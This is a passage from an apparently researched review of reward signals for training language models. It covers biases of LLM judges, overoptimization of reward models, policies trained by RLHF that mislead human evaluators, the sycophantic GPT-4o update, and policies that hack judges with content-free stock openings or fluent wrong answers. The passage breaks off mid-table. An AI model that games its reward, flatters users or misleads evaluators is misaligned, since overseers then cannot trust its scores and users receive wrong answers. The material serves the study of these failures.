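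Lee and colleagues warned of "the potential risk of transferring biases from off-the-shelf LLMs to generated preferences" and added that reinforcement learning might amplify those biases. They recommended treating the judgments of trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Position and length

Most measurements of judges' biases use fixed sets of answers and involve no training. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including the frontier models of April 2026. It measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first-listed answer's win rate was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as 2.5 Pro, had a gap of 0.125. Both Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave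 almost identical verdicts when rerun on the same pairs, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have rated them excellent.

Older open models did worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of cases.

When a model produces AI labels by comparing two answers, their order can influence its choice. Lee and colleagues addressed this position bias by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. They found the bias especially common in smaller models, which may help explain why PaLM 2 XS agreed with human choices between summaries only 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the largest version. Direct scoring removes this bias because the judge grades one answer at a time.

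Length is different, because a single answer can be long or short. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, with correlations between length difference and verdict all below 0.011. But *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, compared answers with expanded versions of them and found large differences between judges. Llama and two others favoured the longer version, scoring +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero is neutral. Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04).

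Both results can be right. In ordinary pairs, length varies together with accuracy, detail and much else, and their effects can offset one another in a correlation. Adding filler to an answer comes closer to changing only its length. This is also the more relevant test for reinforcement learning, because a policy can pad its answers whenever padding raises the reward.

A judge that shows little length bias in an audit may still favor long answers in training. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the judge gpt-oss-120b had a length correlation of only 0.0024. But when Liu and colleagues trained a small model against it, the share of the small model's answers to medical questions that reached 4,000 characters rose from 4.2 to 97 percent. The audit used pairwise comparisons, while the training used a checklist of criteria. A longer answer can genuinely satisfy more items on a checklist, so some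 of the added length may have been needed to meet the criteria.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. It matters here because developers may well choose a judge from the same model family as the policy.

Measuring self-preference requires a way to decide what score an answer deserves. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code. They counted how often each of 12 judge models passed a criterion that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tests, the ratio was 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about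 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio makes its bias look worse than it is, because its verdicts were 97 percent correct overall, and the ratio of two small error rates can be large even when the difference between them is small.

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with written grading criteria. No program can check the answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. Compared with that vote, and after adjusting for general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. The Llama judges showed no strong self-preference.

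A judge may also pass its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates this from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3 percent, only 6.5 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. Some of the effect remained, particularly in a few larger models. Qwen2.5-32B kept about half of its self-preference on general instructions.

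Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by grouping answers according to how accurately all 12 judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups. But an answer that most judges grade easily may still contain an error that GPT-5 in particular tends to miss. If it wrote faulty code because it misread the problem, it may well misread it again when grading. That would produce a high ratio even if GPT-5 didn't favor answers for being its own.

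Style is another possible cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style by having ten recent models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then graded one another's choices without knowing who had made them. The team found no overall self-preference after controlling for the quality of the choices and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Self-preference returned when the choices were labeled, with the same choices averaging about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt called them "your own selection" and 4.5 when it attributed them to another language model. A scoring prompt should therefore not mention who wrote the answer.

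Awuni and colleagues' results also suggest that the text itself matters. Their judges never saw their own answers, but each family of models got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of its own family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with each token getting about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this predictability shrank the family effect by 61 percent. This is a correlation, and Pombal and colleagues found that predictability had a weaker link to self-preference than answer length or a judge's ability to recognize its own output.

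### Preference leakage

A policy can also resemble the judge because it learned from the judge's text. Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for the inflated scores a policy gets when the judge is related to the model that generated the policy's training data.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model on each set of answers. The copies, called students, competed in pairs, with their teachers as judges. For each student, the leakage score compares its win rate w under its own teacher with its win rate v under the rival's teacher:

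leakage = (w − v) / (w + v), averaged over the two students

The students of GPT-4o and Gemini, built on Mistral 7B, had a score of 23.6 percent. That is about what the score would be if each student won 62 percent of the time when its own teacher was the judge and 38 percent when the other teacher was. The effect didn't appear for GPT-4o and Llama, whose score was about zero.

Leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. The score was 8.9 percent when the judge was a closely related model, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8 percent when it was an older model from the same family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify the teacher was correct 82.4 percent of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini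 roughly in half, so much of the leakage seems to come from style.

None of these experiments used the judge as a reward in reinforcement learning. The closest one trained students by DPO on the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, not on text the teachers wrote, and produced a leakage score of only 5.2 percent. Copying a model's answers seems to transfer far more of its style than learning from its choices does, although reinforcement learning applies a judge's preferences more persistently than a single round of DPO.

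Leakage also affects evaluation. If a team trains a policy against one judge and tests it with a related judge, any bias the two share will count as an improvement. Liu and colleagues' study was open to this problem, because GPT-4o mini was both one of the five training judges and the judge for the final medical test. It gave no obvious advantage to the policy trained against it, which scored 0.296 on a sample of 1,000 questions, compared with 0.317 for the policy trained against DeepSeek-V3.1. But the policies differed greatly in answer length, which could have hidden a small advantage.

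### Judge and policy from the same checkpoint

The judge and the policy are most closely related when they start as the same model, as in Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment. Self-preference then does harm only if the judge favors some of the policy's answers more than others, because an equal bonus for every answer would cancel out. A bonus for predictable text is uneven, since some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others.

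*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. Putting that reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a model answers a question one way 60 percent of the time and another way 40 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 11, and the split becomes about 99 to 1. The model now gives its more common answer almost every time, though it has learned nothing new about the question. Researchers call this sharpening. It improves accuracy if the most likely answer is right, but otherwise it entrenches the error. On a question of values, it turns a mild leaning into a near-certainty. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on rewards derived from the model itself converges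 towards sharpening and can end in collapse.

A judge with a grading prompt does more than report probabilities. The model may spot a flaw in an answer it would have written itself, and then its grades contain information that the probabilities it assigns to answers do not. The practical results are fairly encouraging. Human raters preferred Lee and colleagues' self-judged dialogue policy to its starting point 66 percent of the time. *Grad2Reward* (2026), whose method turns a judge's verdict into finer-grained rewards, used a model with 1.5 billion parameters as its own judge and came close to the results from much larger judges on four benchmarks. Neither result shows whether the gain came from better judgment or from sharpening.

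If most measured self-preference comes from judges that can't recognize wrong answers to hard questions, then a model that judges itself is least reliable on the questions it gets wrong, because it lacks the same knowledge when judging as when answering. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a case in which a model's approval of its own math rose from 72 to 94 percent while its accuracy stayed at 20 percent.

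Lee and colleagues kept their judge frozen, but in self-rewarding loops the judge changes along with the policy. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which self-preference and political bias grew from one round to the next. To trace such drift later, a team has to save every version of the judge.

### Criteria that anyone can read

The best argument for a queried judge is that its criteria are written in the scoring prompt. Preference labels record choices without reasons, which is why Sharma and colleagues needed a regression on 23 features to work out what their labellers liked. Someone who objects to a criterion in the prompt can point to the sentence, change it and rescore the same answers without hiring labellers.

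Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* made this idea well known in 2022, but it still trained a reward model, partly on human helpfulness labels that were not based on a written constitution. Reading the principles was therefore not enough to know what the reward favoured.

Current rubric-based training does not use a trained reward model. In the version Liu and colleagues used, a judge model receives the question, the answer and the question's full list of weighted criteria, and returns a single rating, which is rescaled into the reward.

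They then tested how much the written criteria determine the outcome by training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with each of five judges, keeping the rubrics and prompt the same. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench. After training, the scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. The science results average five training runs per judge. The stated uncertainty for HealthBench comes from resampling the questions, so luck in individual training runs may explain part of the spread in those scores.

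Judges differ in accuracy as well as interpretation, and these scores don't separate the two. Still, many criteria need a lot of interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias that relies on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions disagree about what these terms mean, but a judge has to settle on one reading to give a score. That reading depends on the judge's training, even though the rubric is public.

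Even plainer wording can lead judges and human raters to different grades. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at rating scales whose top level is an absolute, such as "Entirely accurate". One judge seldom gave the top grade for factuality, though human raters often did. On several answers rated for coherence, all five judges gave the top grade, but the human label was one level lower. These observations come from two datasets, and the study did not test whether different wording would have closed the gap.

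Clarifying a rubric where judges disagree can increase their agreement with each other without detectably changing their agreement with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five recent judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using an editing model to rewrite only the most disputed clauses. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria.

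Nor does ambiguity explain everything. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference on criteria as definite as whether a program passes a unit test.

Human graders also have to interpret the rules. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examined grades for Thai bar-exam essays. In one disputed case, all the graders noticed the same missing citation, but the rules did not specify how much to deduct for it. One examiner was strict, two were generous, and three AI judges gave a grade in between. The same split recurred in other disputed grades. A developer who hires labellers has this problem too, though labellers can explain how they read an instruction and the developer can correct them. An AI judge can also produce an explanation on request, but it may not reflect what determined the score.

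Written criteria make part of the reward easier to inspect than labels do, because readers can see what the developer asked for. They still have to test the judge to find out how it applies those criteria.

### Pictures scored against a sentence

Work on images provides a simpler case, in which the criterion is one sentence and the judge, CLIP, has had no preference training. CLIP is a type of model that learns from captioned pictures. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together.

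Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this to teach poses to a simulated humanoid robot. The reward is the cosine similarity between the vector s for the current picture and the vector g for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling":

reward = (s · g) / (‖s‖ × ‖g‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

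A picture's vector also reflects the floor, the lighting and other things that have nothing to do with kneeling. To reduce their influence, the team added a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", with vector b. After scaling all the vectors to length 1, they drew a line through b and g and moved s part of the way towards its nearest point on that line, p:

corrected reward = 1 − ½ × ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

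When α is 0, this equals the plain cosine similarity. When α is 1, only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. Intermediate values mostly worked best, perhaps because the line misses some relevant details. The correction brought the rewards closer to human labels of the pictures, especially for smaller models. The main robot results did not use the correction.

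One human rater judged the robot successful 100 percent of the time on five of the eight poses the team tried, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. The robot succeeded at "hands on hips" 64 percent of the time and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The team suspects that CLIP could not distinguish the arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

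Whether the robot learned to kneel depended heavily on the size of the CLIP model that supplied the reward. It succeeded every time with the largest public model and never with three smaller ones. The match between rewards and human labels improved gradually with size, so it did not show where the jump from failure to success would come.

The simulator's appearance also affected the results. With the same sentence describing the task, the robot learned to kneel 36 percent of the time in the simulator's original colours. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera angle to 100 percent. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute this to realistic pictures being closer to those CLIP learned from. If they are right, the scorer has a systematic error that comes from its pretraining data, even though it uses no preference labels.

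Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reached similar conclusions in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They compared each picture with sentences describing several possible goals, converted the similarities into probabilities and gave a reward of 1 if the right goal's probability passed a threshold. Increasing the vision-language model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate and the trained agents better.

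The wording of the goal also had a large effect. For opening an app on a phone, descriptions such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than commands such as "Open [TASK]". The team guesses that this is because captions usually describe what a picture shows, not an action to take. Both wordings express the same goal to a human reader, so someone who checked only the text would have little reason to expect different rewards. The CLIP reward was consistently somewhat inaccurate, but the true reward rose with it, and the team saw no reward hacking within its training budget.

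## How optimization exploits a trained reward model

Lee and colleagues query a judge to avoid staleness, which occurs when training moves the policy away from the kinds of answers the reward model learned from. The reward model then has to extrapolate. For example, if the labelled answers ran from 50 to 300 words and the longer answer in each pair usually won, the reward model may give a rambling 1,500-word answer a very large bonus, and there is no labelled pair to correct it.

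Extrapolation errors can go either way. During training, the policy learns to write fewer of the unfamiliar answers that the reward model underrates, which is a missed opportunity, and more of those it overrates. So even if the errors average out to zero over all unfamiliar answers, the ones the policy ends up writing are mostly overrated. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list typical results, including long answers, heavy formatting, stock phrases and emojis. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still describes the problem as common to reward models trained on a fixed set of labels.

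### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the damage requires a better score than the one used in training, and collecting enough human judgments for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human labellers. The 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT provided the gold score and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90 percent of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. Because the gold model defines quality in this setup, every disagreement between the two scores is an error of the proxy.

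They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The starting policy's average gold reward is set at 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how much each unit of distance gains early on, and β how quickly that gain wears off. Both depend on the reward model and on the optimization method. For an illustration, take reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.25:

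| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 4.06 | 16 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.64 |
| 11.02 | 121 | 0 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β × log d, equals zero, which is at d = exp(α/β − 1) = exp(1.4), or about 4.06. By a KL divergence of about 121, the policy is no better than when it started. The proxy reward climbs throughout, so a developer who watches only the training score can't see the peak.

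Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw, since it implies an infinitely steep gain at the very start. Picking the best of 60,000 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 10, while reinforcement learning reaches a much larger divergence for the same improvement. A KL value that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

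Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, optimization would partly select for noise, but the gold reward would still rise. If the noise had a third of the variance of true quality, each extra point of proxy reward would bring three quarters of a point of gold reward. This kind of loss lowers α. An actual decline needs another cause, which the team believes is mostly answers outside the reward model's training data, and they associate this with β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed. This is an interpretation of fitted curves, as the team did not score familiar and unfamiliar answers separately.

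If it is right, staleness causes only part of the harm. A scorer that never went stale would still have any errors in α.

The KL penalty did not help much in these experiments. With or without it, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Starting with a larger policy did not make the gold reward peak earlier, although they compared only two sizes.

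Gao and colleagues built both the gold and proxy models on GPT-3, and they acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the two models shared errors, the experiment would not detect them, and real overoptimization would be worse than the curves show.

### How far the preference data can carry a policy

More labels should make a reward model harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but they found no simple law for the effect.

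Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

largest achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The logarithm comes from a fact about luck. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels cannot point to anything better than the best of those. A limit on KL divergence caps the gain in a similar way, and the lower of the two caps applies.

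Adding labels therefore yields poor returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only about 40 percent, from 2.53 to 3.55. The KL budget, which limits how far the policy is pushed, should in theory grow in line with log M, so ten times as much data justifies roughly 2.3 more units of KL divergence. With a bigger budget than the data support, the policy starts to exploit errors.

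To test the law, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward, and a curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent. When the labels were noisy, the log M curve fitted that proxy slightly better. The √log M curve had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. The experiments give strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

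The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the quality of the others, so a label on one answer carries no information about a similar one. But reward models are useful because they generalize from labeled answers to similar ones. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and involved no policy training or human labels.

### Labellers who can be persuaded

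In all these experiments the labeller is right by definition. People make mistakes, and a policy may learn to produce answers they misjudge. Fitting the reward model more accurately to their labels would not prevent this.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 9 percentage points for the story answers and by 14 points for the programs, but barely changed the share of correct answers.

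Wen and colleagues also measured how often evaluators accepted the model's answers to problems it got wrong both before and after training. For stories, this false-positive rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with a reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with one fitted to general chat preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that often passed the evaluators' own tests.

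These numbers need a large caveat because the code cut the stories very short before the policy received them, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. In a rerun with the full text, a newer model and a prompt to reason first, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

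Chandna and colleagues then cut the inputs again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the fall in accuracy seems to have depended on other details of the original setup. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They argue that cutting long inputs is common practice, and that a reward model that doesn't see the story simulates a person who has no time to check it.

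The story experiment shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the scorer has the information to tell right from wrong, which leaves only persuasiveness to reward. That may well describe some very hard tasks, but it is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming experiment is more credible. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. However, this experiment did not use a trained reward model. It rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which were chosen to imitate how the evaluators checked code.

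### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is a less controlled example. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

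The early assessment in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI made several changes at once, and the account describes no training run that isolates any of them. It also does not specify whether a fitted reward model converted the ratings into scores.

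OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on both, so the trial was a weak check for sycophancy.

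OpenAI knew which signals it had added and could identify a likely cause within a week of the release. Outsiders could see the flattery but couldn't connect it to the ratings.

Users give thumbs-up ratings in their own conversations, while hired labellers follow instructions and usually judge other people's conversations. The episode is therefore stronger evidence about user feedback than about RLHF in general.

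*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that when people label a policy's outputs, the policy can influence those labels and, through them, the reward model.

### Refitting on fresh labels

A developer can counter staleness directly by having people compare the current policy's answers, refitting the reward model on the results and continuing. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same after each refit and that the distances add up. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, then

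gold reward = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With the constants used above, a single run to d = 8 ends well past its peak, at 0.64. Four rounds of d = 2 gain about 0.85 each, for a total of 3.41. Refitting leaves the term containing α unchanged, so it does not reduce that part of the error. The assumptions are generous, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) refitted a reward model over four rounds, using small models. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. With the first round's reward model, the gold reward fell below zero beyond a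 KL divergence of about 200, but after refitting it stayed positive even at high divergence.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But Wolf and colleagues also refitted the reward model on only the newest labels, which kept the amount of data constant, and the results were still much better than in the first round. Fresh answers therefore help even without more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one.

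The most reliable starting point for each round was the original policy, though returning to it throws away earlier policy training. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model. Refitting the reward model therefore works better before the policy overoptimizes than after.

Each round of retraining needs new labels, a new reward model and usually a new policy run, and pooling the labels makes the training set larger every time. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, call frequent retraining from scratch "computationally onerous". Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, updates the reward model and the policy slightly after every 64 comparisons and collects labels where the reward model is most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional run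 that used 200,000. A conventional run collects all its labels on the starting policy's answers, so many of those labels may be for answers that the policy soon stops producing.

Huang and colleagues use no new labels. Their reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input, and after each step they update a small part of it using the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by about 5 to 8 percentage points with little extra computation. But the reward model's own scores determine which answer counts as better, so if it gives a padded answer far too high a score, that answer becomes the preferred one and the update can strengthen the error.

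AI labels also make frequent refitting more affordable, since Lee and colleagues estimate that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. But each new batch then carries the labelling model's biases.

Refitting can only bring the reward model closer to the preferences of whoever supplies the labels. Wolf et al. and Asghari et al. each used a larger reward model both to supply the labels and to measure success, so neither experiment could show what happens when labellers are wrong. If people prefer flattering answers, new comparisons will record that preference again, perhaps more strongly once the policy has become better at flattery. Hahm et al. found that repeated refitting did not fully solve the problem they studied.

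Frequent updates also make it harder to trace where a bias came from. At one update per 64 comparisons, 20,000 labels produce about 300 versions of the reward model, and a bias may appear in only some of them. To find out later why an answer scored well, a team needs the version that scored it and the labels collected up to that point.

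## How optimization exploits a queried judge

A frozen judge makes mistakes from the first training step, and a policy can learn to write the answers it gets wrong. The judge itself cannot go stale as a trained reward model can, but any measurement of its accuracy goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose a judge accepts 5 percent of the wrong answers that the starting policy usually writes, but 90 percent of an unusual kind. While the unusual kind makes up 1 percent of wrong answers, the judge's overall false-positive rate is about 6 percent. If training raises that share to 80 percent, the same judge's rate becomes 73 percent.

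### Collapse into empty openings

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case that they noticed when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, about ten times larger. For each of 30,000 questions, the judge decided whether the policy's answer matched a reference answer. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply.

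After training, the team gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 percent of them with only the same stock phrase for introducing a line of reasoning. Nearly all the other answers were similar openings. The judge marked about 90 percent of these responses correct.

The run had a KL penalty with β at 0.01, which may be too small to help. When a policy puts all its probability on one answer, its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/p), where p is that answer's original probability. Even for an answer that the starting model gave once in a million attempts, the divergence is only 13.8, so the penalty is about 0.14. If the judge gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, increasing the acceptance rate from 50 to 90 percent raises the average reward by 0.40. Zhao and colleagues rescaled their rewards, so the real figures were different, but a policy incurs this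 penalty once and gets the reward on every question.

Other judges had the same weakness. The team tested ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, on five sets of questions. On average, the 72B judge accepted 66.8 percent of them, Llama 3 70B 80.6 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. Some judges accepted particular responses far more often than their averages suggest. Claude, for example, accepted one response 57.7 percent of the time on one set of maths problems.

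Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. On 500 normal answers, the 72B judge agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with chance-corrected scores of 0.88 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models rarely answer with only a colon, so a test built from their normal answers contains few such cases.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, those with 7 and 14 billion had low false-positive rates and good agreement on normal answers, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, overlooking the answer they are supposed to grade. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, and the results partly support it. The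 72B judge's false-positive rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on open-ended reasoning questions.

Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, had erratic effects. The 72B judge's rate dropped from 51.4 to 5.3 percent on one general set of questions but rose from 87.6 to 95.5 percent on GSM8K. For the 7B judge, the GSM8K rate went from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. A developer who tested this fix on one subject could make the reward worse on another. (The team had more success with retraining the judge, which turns it into a trained scorer.)

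Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also saw a policy hack a judge that had the true answer, using models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the policy's weights, rose as the true reward collapsed. They argue that hacked rewards often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change such as odd formatting moves the score a lot. Penalizing large gradients kept the policy off those peaks and prevented the hacking in their example. However, their theory does not rule out training settling on a broad, flat region of answers that the judge consistently overrates.

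### Fluent wrong answers

Wrong answers that look like ordinary good work may form such a region, particularly when the judge has no reference answer. Zhou's model learned to produce wrong maths answers that it then approved itself. Judges from other model families also accepted such answers, and a strict panel of judges from three families accepted 55 percent of them, so the errors did not depend on a quirk of one model.

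Zhou also notes that the gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is at most 1 − accuracy, since a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent. Accuracy in this experiment was 20 percent, so the gap could have been as large as 80 points, and it reached 74. On a task where the policy is right 95 percent of the time, the gap couldn't exceed 5 points. The experiment suppressed the model's reasoning, which helps explain the low accuracy and left a lot of room for hacking.

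Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate models as judge and policy. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang first fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The judges were eight frozen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang trained 12 pairings of policy and judge. Wang gave each judge the problem and the solution, asked whether the final answer was correct, and computed the reward from the probabilities the judge gave to "Yes" and "No".

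Wang trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), without a KL penalty. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Wang measured accuracy on 200 problems not used in training, using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. The table shows selected results over 150 steps, with a control in which a program rewarded correct answers.

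| Source of the reward | Policy | Accuracy, before → after | Share the judge accepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
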